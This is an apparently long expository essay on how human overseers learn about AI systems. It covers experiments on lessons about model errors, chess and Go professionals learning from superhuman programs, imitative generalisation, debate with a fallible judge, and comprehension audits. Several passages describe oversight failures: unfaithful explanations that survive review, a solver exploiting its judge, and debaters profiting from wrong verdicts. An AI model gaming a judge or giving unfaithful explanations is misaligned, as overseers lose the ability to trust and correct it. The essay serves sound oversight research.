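The exam study's figures show how this could happen. People working alone were right 52.8 per cent of the time. On a pattern with an error ratio of 0.5, the model is right 66.7 per cent of the time, so an average person who obeyed the guideline and answered alone would score about 14 points lower than by following the model. IntegrAI is designed to avoid such advice by comparing the model with people. But when people are 20 points less accurate than the model overall, there may be few questions on which ignoring it helps them.

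Stringham and colleagues reused questions and automatic descriptions from the earlier exam study in their own experiment, but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. The 20 participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They judged 20 questions, studied the model's strengths and weaknesses with practice and feedback, then judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's errors, and the average improvement was large compared with the differences between people (p = .0009).

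This test is closer to forward simulation than to assisted accuracy, and also closer to what many overseers do. For example, an overseer who suspects that an AI has marked an exam wrongly can pass the exam to a colleague.

The experiment does not show that the lessons improve decisions. The researchers did not measure team accuracy again, so the only figures are the earlier ones, 75.0 per cent without lessons and 74.4 per cent with them. The experiment also had no control group that judged the questions twice without lessons in between.

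Five questions that fitted none of the lessons may also have inflated the gain in the main score. The researchers added them to see whether people would recognise that no lesson applied. Accuracy on these questions rose from zero to 63 per cent, but nobody could have known beforehand which questions the lessons would not cover. If the five were among the 20 questions in the main score, they alone would have added about 16 points to it. The average gain was between 11 points, the figure for people with graduate training in computer science, and 20, the figure for everyone else.

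The result also weakens Stringham and colleagues' own suspicion that inaccurate descriptions were partly why the earlier lessons failed, because their participants learned from the same descriptions. Most of these descriptions only named a subject, such as sociology or marketing, and the participants' limited knowledge of those subjects is a more likely reason for the failure.

### Reminders at the moment of decision

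People can also get a description of a model's weakness at the moment it applies, so they don't have to remember it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this with 225 people in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Each person either spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. They worked alone, with a simulated AI, or with the AI and short descriptions of its behaviour.

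Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right about 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. In the bird task, it confused two species of woodpecker. When a case belonged to a weak group, people in the third condition saw how often the AI was wrong on such cases. The descriptions covered what the AI tended to get wrong, not why, so they could be useful without accurately representing its reasoning.

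People who had both the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 points on reviews and 8 on birds. On satellite images, people were already right about 90 per cent of the time, and neither the AI nor the descriptions made a significant difference. Adding descriptions to the AI did not produce a significant overall gain in any of the tasks, although the researchers conclude that descriptions can significantly improve teamwork.

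The descriptions helped most clearly on the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on them than people working alone, but people who also saw the descriptions did not. A reader warned by a description can look at the bird again and correct the AI's answer.

The descriptions did not help people judge the reviews they applied to, even though people could have worked out most of the answers from them. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right about only 20 per cent of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, a person who always chooses the opposite will be right about 80 per cent. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to overrule the AI when they knew it was probably wrong. A lesson may therefore have to teach people what to do when the model is probably wrong, as well as where it fails.

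### Learning a model's clues without understanding them

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), Lai, Liu and Tan used the same hotel reviews to teach people the task itself, which was to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. Participants studied patterns that a model had found in 800 genuine reviews and 800 fake ones, which online workers had written about imagined stays at Chicago hotels. Some participants read general guidelines, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives. Some practised on ten reviews with the model's most important words highlighted, and some did both.

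In an experiment with 480 people, those who had taken a tutorial then judged without help whether new reviews were genuine or fake. They were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the model. They did better than people with no training, but the difference was significant for only two of the five tutorials. In a second experiment of the same size, people who also saw coloured highlights during the test, marking words as signs of a genuine or fake review, were right more than 70 per cent of the time.

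Interviews with 16 graduate students suggest why people learned so little. All 12 who had seen highlighted examples were confused about why particular words counted as signs of deception, and seven of them resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. One recited that "Chicago" was deceptive. People who invent a stay tend to name the city because they can't name specific places, but someone who has memorised only the word may apply the clue where it fails. For example, a genuine guest at a New York hotel might mention Chicago as a comparison.

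The tutorials taught even less about the model's weaknesses. The model had classified all ten practice reviews correctly, so learners saw no example of the clues producing a wrong classification. Lai and colleagues recommend that future tutorials cover a model's flaws as well as its strengths.

### What a wrong lesson does

A false lesson about a model can lead an overseer to reject its good work or miss its mistakes. Suppose she oversees an AI that grades answers. If she wrongly learns that it marks short answers badly, she may overrule good marks. She may also let bad marks through if she believes it is reliable on calculations when it isn't, and so skips checking those answers.

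The false warning is easier to discover, as with false critiques of code, because the overseer will keep rechecking short answers and finding nothing wrong. She will discover the false reassurance only if she also checks some calculations at random.

A true lesson can have the same effects if people apply it too widely. In the experiment by Stringham and colleagues, participants learned that the model did well on sociology questions, and they seem to have extended this to moral dilemmas, which no lesson mentioned. They predicted that the model would fail on a moral dilemma 16 times before the lessons and only three times afterwards. Their accuracy at anticipating its errors on these dilemmas fell from 64 to 12 per cent. They also learned that the model was bad at calculations, which probably made them too suspicious of it on machine learning and statistics, where their accuracy fell too.

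Even when people apply a lesson correctly, it can mislead them about the cases it doesn't cover. Cabrera and colleagues found signs that people relied on the AI more for ordinary cases after seeing descriptions of its weak spots. This was sensible in that experiment, because the AI was right about 95 per cent of the ordinary cases and the descriptions covered seven of its eight mistakes. The same reaction would be dangerous if people were taught only the single pattern found for GPT-4o, because almost nine in ten of its errors fell outside that pattern.

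General lessons about fallibility can also backfire. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions with AI advice, some after a tutorial that corrected their own mistakes and showed that the advice could be wrong. After the tutorial, people who had overestimated their performance became better at deciding when to rely on the AI, but those who had underestimated themselves became worse. The researchers suggest that the second group learned how good they were and wrongly concluded that they were better than the AI.

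### When the model changes

When a hospital buys new software, lessons about the old software may no longer apply, though correct lessons about pneumonia still do. In the comparison on school mathematics, GPT-3.5 had five patterns above the cutoff and GPT-4o had one, so at least four of the five lessons would no longer have applied for anyone who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

An overseer who relies on an outdated lesson can miss more mistakes even if the new model makes fewer. In the earlier example, the AI marked 100 of 1,000 answers wrongly. The overseer caught 30 of those mistakes by rechecking 40 answers that used an unusual method, and missed the other 70. Suppose a new version makes only 80 mistakes, and just four of them are in answers with unusual methods. If she still rechecks only those answers, she catches four mistakes, and 76 wrong marks reach the students, six more than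 before.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports experiments in which people worked with a simulated AI that failed on a simple pattern, such as objects that were both blue and square. People learned from experience when to overrule it. The researchers then updated the AI. The teams did better if the new version failed on only some of the old cases, such as small blue squares, but worse if it failed on new kinds of cases, even though the AI had become more accurate.

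Developers can train a new version of a model to avoid errors the old one didn't make, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) reduced this loss by adapting the training to individual users. The trade-off improved by about 20 per cent on average, and by much more for some people. This approach might suit software with a few regular users, but it would be hard to apply to a general-purpose language model with millions.

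The alternative is to replace the lessons along with the model. Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new descriptions with each update, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends telling users about changes so they can adjust their expectations. An overseer who receives only a notice of a change learns that her lessons may be out of date, but not which ones still hold. Someone has to test the new version and describe its errors again, and the overseer then has to unlearn the old patterns as well as learn the new ones.

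## Chess and Go: experts taught by stronger programs

Lessons about the subject itself remain useful after any one model is replaced, but they are hard to obtain when a system is better at the subject than any person, because nobody can write or check them. Chess and Go programs have been better than any person for years. Professionals in both games study with these programs, and researchers can measure whether the professionals play better afterwards.

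In the most ambitious attempt, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new ideas inside a chess program and taught them to four of the world's best players. The program, AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search that uses the network to explore how the game might continue.

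### Finding an idea that has no name

When the network processes a position, each of its layers turns the position into a list of numbers, called activations. One of the layers the team studied has 16,384 of them. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers, which amounts to a set of weights, one for each activation. The weights give every position a score for how strongly the concept is present:

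score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ

Each z is an activation and each v is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers take the line of play that AlphaZero's search rates best in a position, along with worse lines that the search also explored. They look for weights that give the best line a higher score than the worse ones at every step, or a lower score at every step if the plan is to avoid something. Of the weights that meet this condition, they choose those with the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero.

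Suppose there were only three activations, with values of 3, 1 and 5 after the best move and 1, 2 and 5 after a worse one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give scores of 3 and 1, so the first activation is enough to tell the moves apart. With thousands of activations, some weights would tell them apart by coincidence. The team makes this less likely by comparing the best line with several worse ones that branch off at different moves.

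The starting positions came from AlphaZero's own games. To find advanced ideas, the researchers kept positions in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions' Elo ratings differed by 75, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to win about 61 per cent of the available points.

This procedure produces a list of weights without a name or description. To illustrate the weights, the researchers search for other positions in which they score AlphaZero's chosen line above a worse one at every step. Each position becomes a puzzle whose solution is AlphaZero's move.

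### Testing the lesson on another network

Many of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's puzzles. The researchers trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

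In the paper's examples, students learned a concept much faster from its own puzzles than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. The paper links that figure to how the team chose students, so some concepts may have dropped out because every available student already knew them.

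The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers extracted one set of basic patterns from the network's activations on human games and another from its activations on AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those from human games, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than one candidate in 50 passed both filters. A concept that passes is unusual compared with a sample of human games, but some player may still have thought of it.

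The teachability filter is a better test of a lesson than most tests in earlier experiments because it is based on the learner's later performance rather than on how plausible the lesson sounds. In the experiment on circuit faults, even explanations that had passed the researchers' checks did not measurably help people, and a filter of this kind would have shown that.

But the filter can't detect a false lesson. It measures how often the student agrees with the teacher, so a student that learned one of AlphaZero's mistakes would score just as well as one that learned a sound idea. It also uses a student built like the teacher, and a person may be unable to learn what another copy of the network learns easily.

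### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept on their own, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and the continuations it had calculated, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases. The study phase has no score because the grandmasters could see the answers.

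| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. "Solved" means that the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn beside the king, then retreated it to the same square. White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. Here it leaves White better because the pawn advance has exposed Black's king, and without that advance White would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying the concept and two of four afterwards.

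The evidence that studying caused the improvement is weak. If studying had no effect and each grandmaster was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would do better one time in 16. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the spread of these results implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be statistically significant, with a p-value of about .02 at best.

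The study had no control group either. The grandmasters may have improved because they had learned in the first round to expect strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility themselves, although they think players at this level already look for such moves. Another group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a comparison group of student networks did in the filtering stage. This control would have been useful because the networks that trained on a concept also got better at unrelated positions.

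Also, nobody could confirm that the grandmasters had learned the intended concept. In the time-series experiment, the researchers knew the rule and could mark people's descriptions of it, but nobody has a full description of the chess concepts to mark against. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop concept as using tactical threats to improve the placement of pieces, but they say that such summaries may miss part of it and that what its puzzles have in common may not be obvious. A grandmaster might have learned the concept or a simpler idea that overlaps with it, or might just have become more willing to give up material.

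### Seventy years of professional Go

The evidence from Go covers far more people, but none of it comes from a controlled experiment. Go players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Programs of similar strength became available to the public the following year. Professionals are not allowed to use them during matches, so any improvement in their match play must come from what they have learned.

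Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo, a strong Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning after the program's own best choice and after the move actually played. The move's score was 100 minus the difference, so chances of 55 and 52 per cent gave a score of 97. Average scores changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

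Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before the strong programs, the move that first made a game differ from all earlier games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves without understanding them, which would be of little use in unfamiliar positions. Shin and colleagues tested this and found improvement even among the moves that differed from KataGo's choice, which were about 60 per cent of the total. Moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices also improved, as did moves between the 21st and the 50th, by which point almost every game had become unique. Memorising therefore can't explain all of the improvement, though players may have learned rules of thumb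 rather than the reasons behind them.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examines 749,190 moves by 1,241 professional Go players from 2015 to 2019. It compares play before and after February 2017, when an update made Leela the first public program to surpass the best players. Before the update, players' moves in the first 30 moves of a game lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, this loss fell by 0.756 points, or 30.5 per cent. The number of serious errors, which lowered the chance of winning by ten points or more, fell by 33.7 per cent, and the size of the worst mistake in a game fell by 21.9 per cent.

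Choi and colleagues had no group of players without access to the programs, so their before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. But they found larger gains among players under 27, and larger gains in China and South Korea than in Japan, where professionals took up the programs more slowly. Crazy Stone, a much weaker program released in 2015, had brought no improvement, so more practice against a computer was probably not enough to improve play.

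Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero for the grading. Many professionals had trained with that program, so a player who picked up its habits would score well even where those habits were no better than human ones. The study with KataGo has a similar problem, since KataGo is the same kind of program. Game results provide a partial check. Younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older ones before 2017 and 58.5 per cent afterwards, although some of them would have improved with age anyway.

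### Seeing the moves or seeing the evaluations

AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, so professionals had to guess the plans behind them. Leela Zero, a later public program, showed several candidate moves for any position, with an estimated chance of winning for each and the sequence it expected to follow. It did not explain in words why one move was better, but the numbers and sequences came from the calculation that selected its move, so they probably reflected the reasons for its choice more faithfully than an explanation written afterwards would.

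Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this difference to test what players learn from. They compared 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals from three periods: before AlphaGo's victory, between that victory and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, and after the release. The gap between the players' moves and the program's best moves barely narrowed in the second period but narrowed clearly in the third, mostly in each player's first 50 moves.

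Players doing military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and players had little or no access to the programs while serving. Their moves did not improve after Leela Zero's release, except in one month, while other players' moves did. But serving players also played at most about one match a month and had little time to study, so they might have fallen behind even without Leela Zero.

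Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning and not just from its moves. The timing supports this, but the periods also differ in other ways. By the third period, players had had longer to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, and they could enter any position into Leela Zero, including one where they had just made a mistake, and get an immediate answer. An experiment could separate these benefits by giving some players a program that shows only its best move and others one that also shows evaluations and continuations. According to Choi and colleagues, Leela was already available for the last eight months of the second period, so players in that period were not limited to watching moves either.

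None of these studies tested the effect of wrong evaluations. The closest evidence is earlier research, described by Choi and colleagues, on chess computers between the 1970s and 1990s, when they were still weaker than the best players. Training with them helped only people who were weaker than the computer. A flawed system may therefore be good enough to teach a beginner but useless to an expert, and an overseer may be unable to tell which of the two she is.

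### A result that shows who was right

Every game of chess or Go ends with a result, an advantage that most oversight work lacks. A professional who misunderstands a program's idea will tend to lose with it, and one who doubts the idea can test it in play. The programs also learned from wins and losses, which is why their evaluations deserve trust even when no human can follow them. Researchers can also use those evaluations to grade a move from 1950 on the same scale as one from 2021.

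A person who reviews code or reads X-rays finds out whether she was right much less often than a chess or Go player does. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and a patient may recover whether or not the diagnosis was right. If an AI system grades the overseer's judgements, her score measures how often she agrees with the system, which is a poor measure of her ability to catch its mistakes.

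The teachability filter has the same limit outside games. Suppose researchers applied it to the system that reports pneumonia whenever a portable machine has left its mark on the X-ray. A student network could easily learn from examples to rely on the mark and agree with its teacher on new images, so the filter would accept the lesson. To reject it, someone would have to find out which patients had pneumonia. The same need arises in a proposal to teach overseers through a written body of knowledge, because the proposal is meant for subjects where answers are hard to check.

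## A proposal to teach the overseer what the model has learned

Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who worked together on AI alignment at OpenAI, looked for a way to teach overseers in subjects where nobody can check the answers. Christiano called the method "learning the prior". Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version under a new name in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. She describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, so it is supported by argument rather than experiments.

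When developers train a model to answer questions, they can reward good answers only if people can recognise them or find out the truth by experiment. Suppose a hospital's model has learned from millions of records that a common drug is dangerous for patients with a rare combination of conditions, and no doctor knows this. Nobody can reward the model for reporting the danger. The model might still report it, or it might say the drug is safe, as a well-informed doctor would. Both ways of answering earn the same reward on questions that doctors can answer, so the training results don't show which one the model has learned.

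Mistakes in the training data make this worse. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Barnes points out that a model which learns how to score well in training will reproduce the mistakes in its training data. A model that reports what is true will score lower, because its answers won't match the data where the data are wrong.

Debate does not easily solve the problem either. Barnes imagines two AI debaters who disagree about a physics question. One argues that reasoning from conservation of energy has worked better on past problems than adding up forces, and the other argues the opposite. Both rely on experience rather than a logical argument, so the judge could settle the dispute only by going through all the past problems. Imitative generalisation would go through them once and record the lessons in a form that people can use.

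### Searching for a guide

The method starts with known cases, for which people have the correct labels, and new cases, for which they don't. A computer search looks for a text, z, that helps people label the known cases correctly and that they also find plausible in itself. People then use the best z to label a sample of the new cases, and developers train a model to imitate them on the rest. The search gives each candidate text a score:

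score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here x is a known case, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. P(z) is the probability people assign to z before they see any labelled cases, and its logarithm is the log prior. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person assigns to the correct label after looking at x, if they take z to be true. Its logarithm is the log likelihood, and Σ adds up the log likelihoods of all the known cases. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best z is the one with the score closest to zero.

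The formula comes from Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence. If the cases are independent given z, the z with the best score is the one people would consider most probable if they had time to study every known case and reasoned perfectly. The search replaces this studying, but people still judge what is plausible.

People could not rate every text that a search might try, so they compare a sample in pairs. Researchers train one model to predict which texts people find plausible and another to predict how people would label a case with a given z. The search uses these predictions, and the researchers retrain both models as it reaches new kinds of text. Because both models are trained only to predict people's responses, and not to be right about the subject, knowledge about the subject can improve the score only if it appears in z.

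Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs labelled by people who know what dogs are but don't know the breed names. Every husky in the known photographs stands on snow, but some in the new ones stand on grass. A neural network could easily learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", which people would find a strange way to define a breed.

Suppose there are 20 known photographs, half of huskies on snow and half of greyhounds on grass. Without a guide, people can only guess, so they give each correct label a probability of 0.5. A guide that describes huskies as large, fluffy and wolf-like raises this to 0.9. A guide that tells people to look for snow raises it to 0.99, because snow is easier to recognise than a type of dog. Before seeing any labels, people give the fluffy-dog guide a one in 1,000 chance of being true, since "husky" could mean many kinds of dog. They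 give the snow guide a one in a million chance.

| Guide | Log prior | Log likelihood of 20 labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 × log 0.5 = −13.9 | −13.9 |
| Large, fluffy and wolf-like | log 0.001 = −6.9 | 20 × log 0.9 = −2.1 | −9.0 |
| Snow in the picture | log 0.000001 = −13.8 | 20 × log 0.99 = −0.2 | −14.0 |

The fluffy-dog guide wins, although the snow guide fits the known photographs better. People who use it can then recognise a husky on grass.

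This advantage disappears if the collection grows without becoming more varied. Each extra photograph favours the snow guide by log(0.99 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.095, so its score is higher from 73 photographs onward. With 200, it scores −15.8 and the fluffy-dog guide −28.0. If three of the 200 showed huskies on grass, the snow guide's score would fall to −29.6, below the fluffy-dog guide's, because people following it would give each of those three correct labels a probability of only 0.01. Barnes assumes that both guides fit the known photographs equally well, so the prior determines which scores higher, however many photographs there are. But if a false clue is even slightly easier to use than a true one, a large collection needs some cases that contradict the false clue.

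In the last step, developers use a neural network only on the kind of photograph it learned from, so people can check a random sample of its labels. If they agree with all 1,000 labels in a sample, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that the network differs from people on less than 0.3 per cent of the photographs. That allows up to 3,000 differences in a million photographs, so the check could miss a model that fails rarely but disastrously.

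### Guides compared with attached explanations

A reader asked Barnes how imitative generalisation differed from a simpler plan: training a system to make predictions and explain them, rewarding correct predictions, and penalising explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing in the simpler plan ties the explanation to the reasoning that produced the prediction. The explanation may therefore not help predict what the system will do in new cases. In imitative generalisation, people have to make the predictions themselves using z.

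For example, a network that detects snow could attach the words "large, fluffy and wolf-like" to every husky. Raters would approve of the explanation, and the network would label every known photograph correctly but fail on photographs taken on grass. In imitative generalisation, people have to label the photographs using the description, without the snow detector. If huskies were really thin and smooth-haired, people would mislabel the known photographs and z would score badly.

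This avoids the usual problem of faithfulness. People produce the labels by reasoning with z, so z does not have to describe how a network reached its answers. However, the log likelihood scores z as a whole, so a sentence that nobody uses on the known cases does not affect the score. Such a sentence is no more closely tied to the labels than an explanation attached to a decision, and only people's sense of what is plausible can keep it out of z.

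People can also use a text without learning anything from it. Barnes raises the case of a z that tells people to copy the output of a large neural network. This z would fit the known cases very well, but people would again have to hope that the network generalises correctly. She says people would have to rate it low enough that any text revealing more of the network's knowledge would score higher. That may be hard, because "this network gives the right answers" can be a plausible claim and is true on the known cases.

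### Too much to read and judge

A model's knowledge may not fit into a text that people can use. Barnes imagines a blind person who labels photographs by following written instructions and would have to work out the outline of each dog pixel by pixel. AlphaFold is a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a text containing everything it has learned would be extremely long and would probably mean little to readers. Christiano later came to expect that z would have to be about as large as the neural network whose knowledge it captures.

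In the Island Game, people did worse after reading a correct strategy that was much shorter than z, with only seven clauses. Those players had to remember the strategy, though, while people labelling cases could look at z as they worked. Barnes hopes that AI systems could help labellers find what they need in z, for instance by debating a case and citing only the relevant passages. The labellers would then depend on the debaters to cite the right ones.

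Another option is to make z a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The network handles the details of vision, and people reason from the notes. If a note describes a boat detector as an ear detector, people who rely on it will mislabel dogs, so the search should reject it.

But this works only if people use the reading for ears. If they look only at the final neuron, marked "husky", they will label the known photographs correctly however wrong the other notes are. Barnes relies on the prior to prevent this, expecting people to notice a husky neuron that responded to snow and ignored the ears, tail and coat. They would notice only if the note on the snow detector were correct. A note that called it a "fluffy coat" detector would look sensible and would fit the known photographs, because every fluffy dog in them stands on snow.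 An unfaithful explanation could therefore survive in this version of z.

Barnes compares the proposal with Microscope AI, researcher Chris Olah's idea that people could study a trained network with interpretability tools and use what they learn, without ever letting the network make decisions itself. The search for chess concepts inside AlphaZero was a small step in this direction. Imitative generalisation would search directly for something people can understand, instead of training a network first and interpreting it afterwards. Both approaches need a way to represent knowledge that people can follow and that still captures what a network can learn. Barnes told AXRP that she knew of no workable way to do this.

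Even if people can read z, they may be unable to judge it. If z contains 1,000 independent claims and people are 99 per cent sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If the claims are either all true or all false, the chance is 99 per cent. Most texts would fall in between, and people can't tell where by reading one claim at a time.

Reading the claims two at a time isn't enough either. Suppose z contains the claims that huskies are heavier than malamutes, that malamutes are heavier than Samoyeds, and that Samoyeds are heavier than huskies. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. A debater could easily point out this contradiction, but one that emerged only from hundreds of claims might be impossible to explain to a judge.

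Barnes replies that people only have to decide whether a change makes z more or less plausible, not state the probability of the whole text, and that AI systems can help them. Another objection is that people judge even simple claims about the world badly, which is why they need science. Barnes answers that science mostly supplies more data, and scientists still need a sense of what is plausible to choose among the endless theories that fit it. She thinks no available prior is better than the best judgement of people with AI help. If those people trust a neural network's prior more than their own, they can adopt it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks another source of priors would do better, but the best available judgement may still be too poor to keep false claims out of z.

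### False claims that fit the known cases

Adding a claim to z should lower the log prior, because a longer text has more ways to be wrong. It raises the log likelihood only if the claim helps people label known cases. Suppose people are 95 per cent sure of a false claim that no known case tests. Adding it lowers the log prior by about 0.05 and doesn't raise the log likelihood, so a strict search would leave it out. The search would also leave out a true claim that no known case tests, even if people needed it for the new cases.

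People do not always judge probabilities consistently. They often find a detailed account more convincing than a bare one, although each added detail is another chance to be wrong. A persuasive false claim could therefore raise the log prior they assign instead of lowering it, and the search would keep the claim.

A claim that holds for the known cases but not for the new ones is even more dangerous, because it improves predictions at first. Many huskies have brown eyes, but suppose every husky in the known photographs has blue eyes, and z describes this as a feature of the breed. Unlike the clue about snow, this is a reasonable thing to believe about a dog. People would then mislabel some brown-eyed huskies in the new photographs, and the model that imitates them would make the same mistakes.

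If brown-eyed huskies appeared in 2 per cent of a million new photographs, this one claim could cause up to 20,000 wrong labels. Checking a random sample would not reveal the problem if the checkers used the same z, because they would make the same mistake, much as the medical students came to repeat their AI's mistakes.

To find the mistake, someone would need true labels for some of the new photographs, perhaps from breeders. In other subjects, an experiment might supply the labels. Labels would help most for cases that differ from the known ones, since more blue-eyed huskies would only make the false claim seem more plausible.

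### When the judge of a debate is wrong

Barnes usually imagines people using debate on top of imitative generalisation. Debaters could end an argument by citing z, much as people cite a textbook. A false claim in z could then lead the judge to a wrong verdict in every debate that depended on it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much harm wrong verdicts do when AI systems learn from them.

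Lechner and colleagues start from a position close to Christiano and Barnes's. Much of the theory of debate assumes that AI has an advantage over people because it can do harder computations. They argue that the advantage more likely comes from facts AI has learned about the world, so research on oversight should focus on learning. In their model, however, the debaters learn while the judge never changes.

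In each round, the debaters get a question with two possible answers. A Proposer chooses one and argues for it, a Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but are never told which answer is true. If the judge is accurate, a Proposer can defend the true answer, and only the true answer, against every possible reply. But the debaters don't know at the start which arguments the judge will accept, so a Proposer may choose the true answer and still lose because it hasn't found the right argument.

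Lechner and colleagues define a "debate learning dimension", d, from a tree of all the ways the rounds could go. They prove that d is the lowest limit on false answers that debaters can guarantee if they cooperate, use no randomness and face an accurate judge.

In one of their constructions, the debaters face the same question every time and have 40 possible arguments. Either the true answer is "no" and the judge always says so, or it is "yes" and exactly one argument will convince the judge. The debaters can test two arguments per round, so within 20 rounds they either find the one that works or rule them all out. If they alternate between proposing "yes" and "no" while they search, they give ten false answers, so d is 10 here.

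Suppose the judge wrongly rejects the winning argument the first five times it comes up. The debaters then can't rule out any argument until they have tried it six times. The proof implies that they will give at least about 50 false answers on average in the first 200 rounds, whatever strategy they use. More generally, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, and Lechner and colleagues give a randomised strategy that keeps the average to at most 16 × k × d. A system that learns from labelled examples can do much better, because k wrong labels need cause only slightly more than k mistakes when k is large.

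This is a worst case because the wrong verdicts come when they do the most harm. A tired judge's mistakes would be more scattered. But a judge who had learned a false claim from z might reject the same sound argument every time it came up, even after the fifth time.

Lechner and colleagues also show that a common way of scoring debaters can fail to separate good Responders from bad ones. If a Responder's score is the number of rounds it loses in the worst case, every Responder does equally badly, even one that never really objects, because some Proposers always have an unanswerable argument. The researchers recommend counting only the rounds that the Responder could have won. In their example, the original score allows false answers in at least a quarter of all rounds on average, while the new score limits false answers to an average of 1.5 in total.

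They also suggest that developers explore debaters that cooperate, but their evidence for this is weaker. In their example, competing debaters who meet the paper's standard of optimal play give false answers in half of the rounds, while cooperating debaters give at most one. The competing Proposer does badly because it keeps guessing at a question whose verdict always reveals the true answer. A competing Proposer that remembered the verdict would also meet the standard, and would give at most one false answer. The false answers therefore result more from the loose standard than from competition. Competition helped in the experiment that trained models on mathematics problems, where adding a critic stopped the solver from exploiting the judge.

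### Auditing what people understand

An organisation that relies on people's understanding needs a way to check it, whether they learned from a text like z or from an AI assistant. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes such a check for the companies that build the most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, so their staff may be approving work they could not explain.

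In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. At short notice, they call the people responsible to a meeting that might last 90 minutes. Those people can use AI tools to find and display their work, but must answer the auditors' questions themselves. Each important part of the design, code and process needs someone in the group who thoroughly understands it, and someone must be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows.

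If the team fails, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the company suspends that department's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases.

Auditors can discover a widespread problem by examining a random sample of projects. If a proportion f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits, so auditors would also need to look for warning signs such as a sudden rise in the amount of code a team produces.

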